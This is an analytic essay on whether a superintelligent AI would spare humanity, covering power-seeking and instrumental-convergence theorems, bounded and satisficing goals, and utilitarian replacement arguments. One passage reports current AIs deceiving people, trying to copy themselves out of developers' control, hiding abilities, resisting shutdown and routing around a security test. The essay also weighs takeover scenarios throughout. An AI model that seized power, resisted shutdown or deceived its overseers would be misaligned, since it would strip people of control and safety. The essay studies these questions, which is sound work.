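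### A proof that an indifferent agent won't leave us alone

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked with Soares on a mathematical version of the argument, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), they say they wanted to make precise the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that agents with almost any goal would want to acquire resources. They also wanted to answer people who expected powerful agents to leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

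The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones, which it can then use in any region. Its total value is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. The agent knows the outcome of every plan and carries out the one with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if that region's state doesn't affect this total.

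The proofs concern what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a way of exploiting a region that gives back whatever it uses and produces something extra. For example, solar panels eventually produce more energy than went into making them. Suppose such an opportunity exists in the region where humans live, and the agent can take it without disturbing its plans elsewhere. If the agent is indifferent to the region (c is zero), then at least one of its best plans exploits the region, even if the extra resources are useless to it. This only shows that we can't count on being left alone.

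The result is stronger when c is above zero, meaning that the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. In that case, every best plan exploits the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a version of their result for agents that care a little about what happens in the human region. Let Δu be the largest difference that the state of this region could make to the agent's total value. If using the region's resources elsewhere would add more than Δu, every best plan still exploits the region. This is the same rule as for fixed-weight caring, with Δu in place of w and the gain elsewhere in place of cR.

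The mathematics is not difficult, and the paper says that readers who already find the idea obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems alone don't show that anyone dies, because in the proofs an agent "exploits" a region if it takes just one new resource from it. A single solar panel in the Sahara would be enough.

The paper's worked example, the Bit Universe, gets closer to that. Each region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or already burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it cares about some regions more than others. If it is indifferent to the human region, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the human region has bits, it burns every bit in the human region, or every bit but one. If it left two, it could always burn one of them and use the energy to improve something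 elsewhere.

An agent that cares about the human region doesn't leave it alone either. It turns what it can there into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most a single 0. If the people in that region liked their 0s where they were, they would be no happier than if the agent didn't care about the region. The agent may even burn a 0 in a region it cares about more and keep a 1 in a region it cares about less, because a bit is protected by already having the value the agent wants. To spare us, an AI would have to want something close to what we want, not just care what happens on Earth.

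Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this to the argument from abundance. They argue, as Soares did again in 2023, that an indifferent agent will leave the Earth alone only if stripping it would use up more resources than it yields. They think stripping it is unlikely to yield so little, because a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. These figures match the tenfold ratio that Soares later recalled.

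This part of the argument works best for an agent that can take the Earth's resources at leisure. It is much less informative about how many people would die if the agent were in a hurry or still had enemies. The model also treats total value as a sum over separate regions, so it cannot represent an agent that values everything else slightly more when humans are alive, or one that values its total resources by their logarithm. Those are the two agents that could spare us because they care by shares. And because the model counts only the final state, its agent is indifferent between sparing people and killing them and then building identical people later. The model therefore assumes the kind of goals that Greenblatt agrees would be fatal but doubts that AIs will have.

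Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could work out the best plan for a universe. A limited agent might fail to find the plan that strips the Earth, but they expect that a sufficiently powerful agent that found the plan would carry it out. Later philosophers have been cautious about results of this type. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists the paper among attempts to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds a formal framework and finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that this may not help much in predicting what AIs will do.

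A real AI might not weigh gains and losses at all. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a reply to Greenblatt's essay, Levin observes that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. He expects a significant share of future failures to have similar causes. In one of his examples, the results of a physics experiment upset an AI's whole picture of the world, and it sets out to kill everyone, even at great sacrifice and risk to itself.

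## Whether a powerful AI would want everything

The argument that an indifferent agent takes everything depends on the agent always being able to do at least slightly better with more resources. Many goals don't seem to work that way. For example, someone who wants a cup of tea has no use for a second kettle.

How much an AI wants could be limited in several ways. It could have a *bounded goal*, one whose value can't exceed some maximum however many resources the AI has. Its goal could concern only a certain place or period. Or it could be a *satisficer*, an agent that stops once an outcome is good enough by its own standard, even if it could do better.

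### Ten paperclips

Suppose a maximizing agent wants ten paperclips to exist a year from now and cares about nothing else. Any outcome with at least ten is worth 1 to it, and any other outcome is worth 0. It makes ten and locks them in a vault that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during the year. If vaults fail independently, a second one with ten more paperclips cuts the chance of losing both sets to one in a million. With four vaults, the chance of losing everything is one in a trillion, and a fifth would make it a thousand times smaller.

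The fifth vault adds less than a trillionth to the agent's expected value, but an agent indifferent to humans will still build it, even if the material has to come from the ground we live on.

The gain from each extra vault does shrink very fast. After a hundred vaults, one more would add about one part in 10³⁰⁰. Real risks are also not independent, so anything that could destroy a hundred vaults would probably destroy the next one too. A rival superintelligence built by humans could do that. If leaving us alive carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a rival, the agent would have a much stronger motive to remove that chance than to build another vault. A bounded goal therefore weakens the agent's motive to take our resources but does not reduce the threat we pose to it.

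A limited goal also makes the agent more patient. It loses nothing from the month's delay if its vaults are already finished, whereas an unlimited agent loses 25 billion stars. Even a slight liking for people, or a small payment from someone else, could outweigh what it would gain from more matter.

Limiting a goal in time can work even better. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or repurpose your atoms, because doing so would delay the milk.

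Limits on where an agent's goal applies are less dependable. An agent that cared only about the solar system would not mind if waiting for us put some galaxies out of its reach, but the Earth would be a larger share of what it could use. If its goal concerned the Earth itself, such as covering the surface with solar panels, it would want the part of the planet that we need.

### Stopping at good enough

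A maximizer with a bounded goal keeps trying to get closer to the maximum, whereas a satisficer can stop once it reaches its target. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer that values paperclips in proportion to their number and has a target of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected number is nine, so it has met its target and doesn't need to recount the paperclips or build vaults for them.

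But this does not determine which good-enough plan the satisficer will choose. As one reader of Armstrong's post pointed out, it would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. A plan that turned the whole Earth into paperclips would also meet the target.

The reader suggested that the agent ignore any paperclips beyond the ninth *before* calculating expected value. That makes the gamble almost worthless. It also turns the agent back into a maximizer with a bounded goal, so it would again have a use for more vaults.

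Whether we would survive a satisficer therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. Our chances would probably be poor if it picked at random from everything a superintelligence could bring about. They would be much better if it picked the plan that took the least effort, unless that plan was to build another AI to do the work.

### Yudkowsky's case for unlimited appetite

Yudkowsky first argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that customers won't want an AI to be lazy about their requests either.

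Yudkowsky thinks training makes AIs tenacious. Solving hard problems requires a system to notice its errors, back up and try another approach, so training on harder problems teaches it to do this more. His example in 2024 was an OpenAI model that found an unintended way around a broken security test. He also points to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn although it has no emotions. A version that let its opponent have a pawn or two when it was certain to win would not be simpler to build.

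This argument assumes that an AI that is tenacious at a task will also seek more resources. Stockfish is tenacious, but its goal is limited to one game, and it doesn't try to acquire more computers after checkmate. A company that wants to sell a cure for cancer needs an AI that won't give up on finding one, but it has no commercial reason to want an AI that goes on to acquire galaxies. However, an AI's modest behaviour so far would not reassure Yudkowsky much, since he says that people who seem to have no ambition have never actually been offered the universe.

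He next argues that one ambitious AI is enough. Some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but that "doesn't prevent Elon Musk from existing". If OpenAI stopped after building an easygoing AI, Meta or one of a dozen startups would keep developing AI.

This assumes that the easygoing AIs would let the ambitious one take what it wanted. They might not if it threatened something they valued. If an easygoing AI had already taken control of the world, it could prevent anyone from building a successor. Competition between companies affects which AI takes over but has no further effect once an AI is in charge.

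A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a satisficer, an AI that settles for a good-enough outcome, might prefer to make modest requests, since trying to take over would arouse opposition. If so, the AIs that do take over will tend to be the ambitious ones. The exception is an AI with a small goal that seizes power only to stop people from switching it off.

### Lazy agents with ambitious servants

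The technical part of Yudkowsky's case begins with the possibility that a satisficer builds a maximizer. He says that if a very lazy person could create tireless genies, creating them might be the laziest thing to do. Armstrong had made a similar argument about an AI that can rewrite itself. Turning into a maximizer can be an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target, because a maximizer does at least as well by the satisficer's own measure as another satisficer would.

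One of Armstrong's readers found a case where it is the *only* way. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is about to toss a coin on a game show. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns those down she is offered ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because they meet her target, so her expected winnings are

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

This is below her target. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will hold out for the ten, and her expected winnings rise to

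½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Sally rewrites herself because she would otherwise fall short of her target. Another reader objected that a satisficer already sure of its target would have no reason to change. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong says more carefully that a satisficer can always accept the best option, whereas a maximizer can't always accept one that is merely good enough. A satisficer is therefore free to become a maximizer, and sometimes needs to, but Armstrong's argument doesn't show that it always will. An AI that also preferred not to create powerful agents, or not to risk losing control of them, might well refrain.

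### One unlimited goal among a hundred

Yudkowsky's last argument allows for an AI with many goals, most of them easy to satisfy. He expects training to produce a messy collection of perhaps a hundred goals. If even one is broad enough that the AI can always satisfy it a little better by using more energy, the AI has a reason to enclose the Sun.

If an AI with a hundred goals adds up their values, more resources can still raise the total when ninety-nine of the goals have reached their ceilings, as long as the hundredth has not. If each goal had an independent 3% chance of having no ceiling, the chance that at least one of the hundred had none would be about 95%.

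Independence is a large assumption, though, because the same training process produces all the goals. If that process tends to produce goals about the task at hand, having a hundred goals doesn't make it nearly certain that one is unlimited. The argument also assumes that none of the other goals conflicts with the unlimited one. One of them might be an aversion to taking things from people, which the AI would have to weigh against whatever it could gain from the Earth.

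Yudkowsky expects at least one of the AI's goals to be unlimited because he thinks a goal that covers everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with an extra mechanism to limit it in space, time and effort. Training is therefore more likely to find it. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, he and Soares call this their central reason. They think planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning to push it only a little and never build anything that would push harder. They describe the arguments about lazy people and unsatisfied preferences as simplifications of this point.

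Whether a powerful AI would want everything depends on what training favours. If someone writes a goal as a formula, limiting it may take an extra mechanism. But for an AI trained only on tasks that end, learning to finish them might be simpler than learning to value the whole future.

### Tenacity in current models

AIs already misbehave in ways that resemble a pursuit of power. In an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith lists cases in which they have deceived people, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control, hidden their abilities or resisted shutdown. He thinks most of these cases have fairly familiar explanations: the AI was trying to finish its task, had slipped into a recognizable persona, or was pursuing a goal such as being helpful or harmless. He has yet to see an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term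 goal, though he warns that this could change fast.

Carlsmith reads these incidents as good evidence of tenacity but much weaker evidence of unlimited appetite. An AI with a bounded goal and an AI that wants the universe may both fight through an obstacle to finish a task. Once the task is done, the first can stop, while the second looks for more to do. The most informative experiment would therefore observe what an AI does when it has finished its task and still has resources to spare.

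Carlsmith allows that some of the cases might reflect a drive towards power or survival for its own sake. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), describes a much simpler system that shows how something similar could arise. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system with broad knowledge of human affairs would make this mistake, since any current language model can explain why it is a mistake.

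He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked if it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused because its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This answer counts against the old worry that an AI would take its instructions literally because it didn't understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a model can give the right answer to a hypothetical question without being motivated to act that way.

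Carlsmith also doubts that developers need to give AIs long-term goals. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power because they object to the act itself, whatever the results. Yudkowsky's arithmetic would not apply to such an AI, because it would not choose a takeover merely because it produced the highest total. Carlsmith concedes that if the AI did have some long-term goals, it might look for the nearest route that its objections did not cover, and that if an AI had slightly wrong long-term goals and pursued them hard enough, the resulting world would be roughly worthless to us.

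### Do most goals lead to power?

Omohundro's idea that agents with almost any goal would want resources is part of a broader claim, called *instrumental convergence*, that they would also want survival and power. If the claim is true, we can predict that an AI will want more resources without knowing what it wants them for. Several philosophers have recently argued that instrumental convergence supports predictions of catastrophe less than people suppose.

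Gallow tests the idea by drawing an agent's desires at random. The value of each possible world is drawn independently, and every world has the same expected value. He proves that, under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, such as seizing resources or leaving them alone.

He does find that when an agent has more than two options or makes a series of choices, it tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

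A game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one shows why later choices matter. If the agent's preferences are random and there are ten prizes, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will wait on the first day nine times in ten. But Gallow shows that favouring options that lead to more choices is different from wanting to survive. If the safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette leads to further choices for those who live, the agent leans towards the roulette.

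For an AI that already controls the world, the bias towards options is less reassuring than Gallow's even odds. Suppose it could do a hundred things with the Earth, one of which was leaving it to us. If it valued these options at random, it would rank leaving the Earth to us first only one time in a hundred.

However, an agent with random desires has some attitude to every possible world, including those with humans in them, so it isn't indifferent to us and could turn out to love us or hate us. Gallow's results are evidence against the idea that almost any goal makes an AI hoard resources, but they don't show that an AI that only wanted as many paperclips as possible would leave any matter unused.

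The one-in-a-hundred figure also depends on how we count the options, and Thorstad raises a similar objection to the best-known theorem in this field. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that, in certain environments, keeping more options open is best under most ways of shuffling the agent's rewards among the possible states. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, so under most of these shuffles the best policy is to avoid shutdown.

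Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most of the shuffled agents will go there. Either Dreamland is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent will see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states does not reliably predict its behaviour.

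Thorstad also doubts that shuffling rewards shows how an AI might easily have turned out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he was ever likely to have. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to choose a crime.

Thorstad's broader complaint is that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AIs will want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. An indifferent agent would do that, so he is really objecting to the prediction that AIs will be indifferent.

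Thorstad also considers an agent that does object to disempowering humanity, but cares so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighs the objection. He calls this "rapid swamping". An example is the agent that values our survival at eight million stars but kills us to avoid a month's delay. He thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect misalignment that severe.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most agents want power. He calls one position more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes or make them more probable. If one position is more powerful than another in every direction, any agent that maximizes expected value and prefers some outcomes to others will choose it.

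Few real choices are so clear-cut, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 11 in 12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1 in 4 rather than 1 in 9.

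Tarsney argues that the difficulty largely disappears when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would find that tempting, unless they were already doing very well without it or had to give up too much to get it. This makes his result more useful for predicting a takeover than for predicting what the AI would do afterward, since an AI with that much power could also leave the Earth alone.

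Tarsney leaves open how far gaining power requires taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza without having to disempower the rest. Similarly, humans who could no longer interfere with an AI would take little or no power from it. The AI might still strip the Earth, but only if its final goals gave it a use for the material.

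## Why a strict total utilitarian faces the same choice

A strict total utilitarian values our welfare and would spare us if doing so used no resources. But it can always use more material to support another happy mind. Our survival therefore depends on how much welfare the resources that sustain us could support in some other form.

### Two hundred thousand minds for each of us

About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Suppose the agent can build conscious digital minds that use 100 watts each, the same as a human body, and that their lives are as good as ours. This sunlight could run 1.7 × 10¹⁵ of them. There are about eight billion of us, so the agent would get more than 200,000 minds for each person it gave up. Even if each mind had only a thousandth of a typical person's welfare, the exchange would multiply total welfare by about 200.

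Sharing the light with the agent wouldn't save us. It could keep everyone alive in shelters by leaving about 80 trillion watts of light for growing food and using the rest. But the same 80 trillion watts would run 800 billion digital minds, a hundred for every person in the shelters, so the agent would want that light too. Uploads would have a better chance because they don't need farms, but the agent would keep running them only if no other mind could get more welfare out of the same electricity.

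The agent again loses much more from delay than from giving up sunlight. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about 7 × 10³⁵ watts of starlight, enough for 7 × 10³³ minds at 100 watts each, or nearly a trillion trillion minds for each person alive. The agent's concern for us has a fixed weight, and a gain this large easily outweighs it.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could get far more well-being out of 100 watts than the human-equivalent amount I assumed.

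Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Software can copy itself in moments. Fast hardware could give a mind thousands of years of experience in one calendar year, and its designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull our pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom also suspect that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal or mating. An engineered mind could have pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

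The idea is a practical version of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from eating people that a utilitarian would have to feed us all to it. It is hard to imagine one life millions of times better than ours, as Derek Parfit pointed out, but easy to imagine millions of lives. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not distinguish these two possibilities. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that many small benefits can't add up to outweigh a person's life, but not to an agent that only adds up welfare.

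The example of the Earth's sunlight assumes only minds with lives like ours, so it holds even if super-beneficiaries don't matter soon, which is what experts expect. In a survey for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts estimated how much of all digital welfare would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. But the agent would have billions of years to improve on minds like ours.

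### The replacement problem

Philosophers have long argued about a smaller version of this exchange in farming. *Taking Life* (2011), a chapter by Peter Singer on killing animals, discusses the claim that killing a happy animal does no overall harm if it makes room for an equally happy one that would not otherwise have lived. Singer replies that this would not excuse factory farming, where the animals' lives seem to be more a burden to them than a benefit. He adds that if creating happy life is good, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can.

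The human version of this argument, which Dale Jamieson described in 1984, is that a total utilitarian can't object to someone painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with equally happy people. Simon Knutsson revived the problem in *The world destruction argument* (2019). The paper is mainly about negative utilitarianism, the view that our only moral aim should be to minimize suffering. Critics of this view say that a negative utilitarian would have to destroy the world if that were possible. Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, face at least as serious a problem.

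In a case Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace us with new beings, here or elsewhere, so that total future well-being is slightly greater. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world without suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. Knutsson finds these killings harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, which at least resembles putting down an injured animal.

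Some utilitarians welcome the idea of replacing humanity. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks we should step down if wiser and happier beings can take over, and who imagines a sky in which every star is a "blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never endorsed killing anyone to bring this about, and he may have a gradual change in mind. A strict total utilitarian would care whether humanity was killed or gradually replaced only because of the effects on welfare. Waiting a century for everyone now alive to die of old age would mean losing about 300 galaxies.

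Other utilitarians deny that their theory treats people as mere containers for happiness. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* describes Connie, who is as indifferent about which person to save as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. A utilitarian can agree that Connie is making a mistake. On this account, your happiness and Bob's happiness are separate goods of equal weight, and losing one is still a loss even when someone else gains more.

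This gives the agent something to regret but doesn't change its choice, because 200,000 separate goods still outweigh one of the same size. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* treats death and replacement as a problem about which outcomes are good, so a utilitarian can solve it by adjusting the theory of value. For example, the agent could count each death as bad in itself, apart from the happiness it prevents. It would then no longer rank outcomes by welfare alone, and the extra badness would have to be enormous to outweigh a month's delay. Ranking outcomes by average welfare wouldn't help either if the replacements were happier than we are.

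### Bostrom's galaxy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers building an AI that does whatever is morally right. He supposes that the right act turns out to be the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium, and we would probably all die. Bostrom would rather set aside a preserve for us, such as the Milky Way, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium.

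By Ord's later estimate, the AI could reach only about 20 billion galaxies. The preserve would then take one part in 20 billion, about the same share as the AI would lose through a four-month delay. This assumes that the AI can still build and launch its probes here. If it had to send one small probe to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, and do all its building there, it would lose about one part in 2,000 of the reachable universe.

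Bostrom says that anyone who prefers the preserve can't be putting moral permissibility above everything else, though they may still give morality great weight. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who quotes the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), doubts that they give it even great weight. The other galaxies will be full of hedonium whichever option we choose, so he thinks they are irrelevant to the decision. The choice only determines whether the Milky Way contains, say, 10²⁴ thriving beings or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive.

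He still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and admits that the argument from fractions might tempt him too. His objection is correct as a point about the strict theory, but the fraction matters because it affects how easily people with different moral views can reach a deal.

### A deal that looks good beforehand

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 0.01% to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. Even 0.01% of the reachable universe is two million galaxies, and 0.01% of the Sun's output alone is more than 200,000 times the light the Earth receives.

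They estimate that, for a total utilitarian, the third division is about 99.99% as good as the best possible one, and that for ordinary people it may be over 90% as good. The table adds a coin toss between the two extremes. For simplicity, it counts each side's worst result as zero.

| Division | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0 | 1 |
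| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss between those two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% to humans, the rest to super-beneficiaries | 0.9999 | 0.9 or more |

Both sides do much better with the deal than with the coin toss. A strict total utilitarian should reject the deal only if its chance of winning everything is above 99.99%. If people asked only for a reservation that meant a month's delay, it should refuse only if its chance of losing was below one in 60 billion. So a strict total utilitarian that is still unsure of winning has a good reason, within its own theory, to promise to leave us the Earth.

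Once a strict total utilitarian has won, it is choosing between outcomes worth 1 and 0.9999, and it prefers 1. Shulman and Bostrom accept this. They say that if super-beneficiaries already exist and everyone complies, simple utilitarianism implies that we should hand over all our resources and "let humanity perish" unless we are still useful. They think the harder problem is to stop either side from violating the other's interests after an agreement. Among other things, they suggest ensuring that most digital minds are happy and want to uphold the agreement. They also note that many people already think it right to protect minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

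The deal also depends on what the other side wants. Ordinary people gain from it because a small share of a vast universe gives them nearly everything they care about. Two groups that both value resources in proportion to their amount would get no more from an even split than from a coin toss for everything. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought, a research organization, therefore expects much less mutually beneficial trade between such groups. It also warns that some groups might threaten to produce things that others hate unless they get more resources. In the longer essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought still considers partial moral agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a very good future.

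### Reasons within the theory

A utilitarian might keep humans because it doubts that digital minds feel anything, but only if that doubt is extreme. In the sunlight example, a 10% chance that the minds are conscious still gives an expected total 20,000 times ours. The agent would prefer humans only if the chance were below about one in 200,000. Commenters on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested this reason for keeping humans and added that digital minds might suffer. If the agent thought they would suffer more than they enjoyed, it wouldn't build them.

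A strict total utilitarian would have a reason to investigate which kinds of minds can be happy before it destroyed the only ones it knew to be happy. That might protect us for as long as the research took. If it then discovered that only biological brains can be happy, it could breed animals or people who were happier than us and needed less food.

The agent might also be wrong about its power. Knutsson notes that an attempt to kill and replace everyone with AI could fail and lose vast amounts of future well-being, or even create vast suffering. He thinks a careful, peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best from a traditional utilitarian point of view. The risk of failure gives a human utilitarian today a strong reason not to make the attempt, but that reason weakens as the agent becomes more secure.

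Many utilitarians think that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating the results of each act. An agent with a firm habit of keeping promises and not killing might never consider replacing us. Knutsson gives three reasons why this doesn't solve the problem. First, killing everyone could still be the right act by utilitarian standards, even if a person with good habits would never do it. Second, the best habits vary from person to person, and it might be best for at least one dictator or company head to be prepared to kill. Third, if people should ever stop and calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this high.

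A promise has the same weakness. Breaking one normally damages trust, which a utilitarian counts as a loss, but an agent in control of everything doesn't need anyone's trust. It would keep its promise only if it had made itself unable to break it or had come to value keeping it for its own sake. In the second case, it would no longer be a strict total utilitarian.

### Moral uncertainty

Suppose an agent is 99% confident in total utilitarianism and gives the other 1% to a view on which killing everyone is the worst thing it could do. To combine the two, it needs a common scale. One option is to count the gap between the best and worst outcomes as 1 on each view. Waiting a month to spare us then loses one part in 60 billion on the utilitarian view, and killing us loses 1 on the other:

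Expected loss from sparing us = 0.99 × 1/60,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000000017

Expected loss from killing us = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Killing us is about 600 million times worse. The agent would spare us even if it gave the second view only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

The result reverses if the agent measures both views in lives. Suppose that, on the second view, each killing is as bad as losing a million happy lives. Killing eight billion people is then as bad as losing 8 × 10¹⁵ lives, but a month's delay loses 7 × 10³³ lives on the utilitarian view. Even an agent that gave total utilitarianism only one chance in a trillion would kill us, although it would think that doing so was almost certainly wrong.

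Shulman and Bostrom recognize that moral uncertainty can lead to either conclusion, depending on how the agent handles it. They find it more plausible that the agent should set something aside for existing humans, even if it thinks other uses of the resources would probably be better. Most people would agree, but total utilitarianism doesn't tell the agent which scale to use.

A strict total utilitarian AI doesn't have this kind of doubt. Its final goal is to maximize the sum of welfare, and it has no more reason to question that goal than a paperclip maximizer has to question its own. For moral doubt to affect its choices, its designers would have to give it the different goal of acting on whichever moral view is correct, or on a mixture of several.

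### Constraints and special concern

An absolute prohibition on killing is what philosophers call a *side constraint*. It would protect us only by overriding the goal of maximizing total welfare, and it might protect us less than it seems to. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone an equal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and have the same right to it, each share could fall below what a human needs to live but still be enough for a digital mind. Humans could then starve without anyone attacking them, so they would also need a secure claim to some resources.

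One could also hold that morality gives us reason to make existing people happy, but no reason to create more happy people. The agent would then have no duty to create digital minds at our expense. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Nor would it protect us once the digital minds exist, because they would then have claims of their own. A milder version gives existing people extra weight, but that weight would have to be astronomical for the agent to accept a month's delay.

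Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposes a more general alternative in *Eigenism* (2026). It weights each being's well-being by its connectedness to the agent, which is roughly how much it shares of the information that makes the agent who it is. Utilitarianism is the special case in which everyone's weight is 1. In Hendrycks's version, beings who carry the same piece of information split the weight it contributes, so a trillion strangers can't outweigh us by number alone. An AI with a long shared history with particular people would have a reason to keep them.

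The sharing rule creates a new danger, though. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that if there were a copy of the Earth elsewhere, the theory would imply that it wasn't bad for everyone here to die, and an AI could make such a copy. It also notes that, by Hendrycks's illustrative numbers, you matter to yourself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger matters to you.

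### Would a utilitarian build one?

*Suicidal Compassion*, a commentary published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, argued that utilitarians at AI companies are a danger to humanity. It dismisses the 0.01% as a terrarium and expects that utilitarians would almost certainly choose blissful AIs over humans if they had to pick. It also cites a guess by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior. However, it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

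Its better argument is that someone who would never choose to kill humanity might still gamble with our survival to improve the odds of a vast, happy future. A strict total utilitarian would readily take that gamble. At 100 watts per mind, the reachable universe could support about 4 × 10⁴⁴ minds, so on this view even a one-in-a-billion improvement in the chance of filling it far outweighs the lives of eight billion people.

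Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the commentary misrepresents effective altruists, many of whom worry about human extinction "almost obsessively". One reader also argued that unwelcome conclusions are not a reason to reject impartiality, since slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

Shulman doesn't identify as a utilitarian. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (2019), a forum discussion that Richard Ngo started, he called it "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" to refuse existing beings one galaxy out of billions. He argued that utilitarians should want to bind themselves in advance never to do such things, because they would gain more from cooperating with everyone else than from fighting.

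Knutsson, who also took part, asked about a dictator who had never made such a commitment and was powerful enough to ignore everyone. Shulman answered that even a dictator might be in a simulation, or might take their own choice as evidence of how rulers on other planets would behave. Knutsson thought these considerations too speculative to rely on. Shulman accepted that one could describe a case where they didn't apply and the dictator would commit atrocities, and said this gave everyone else a reason to keep such a person from power.

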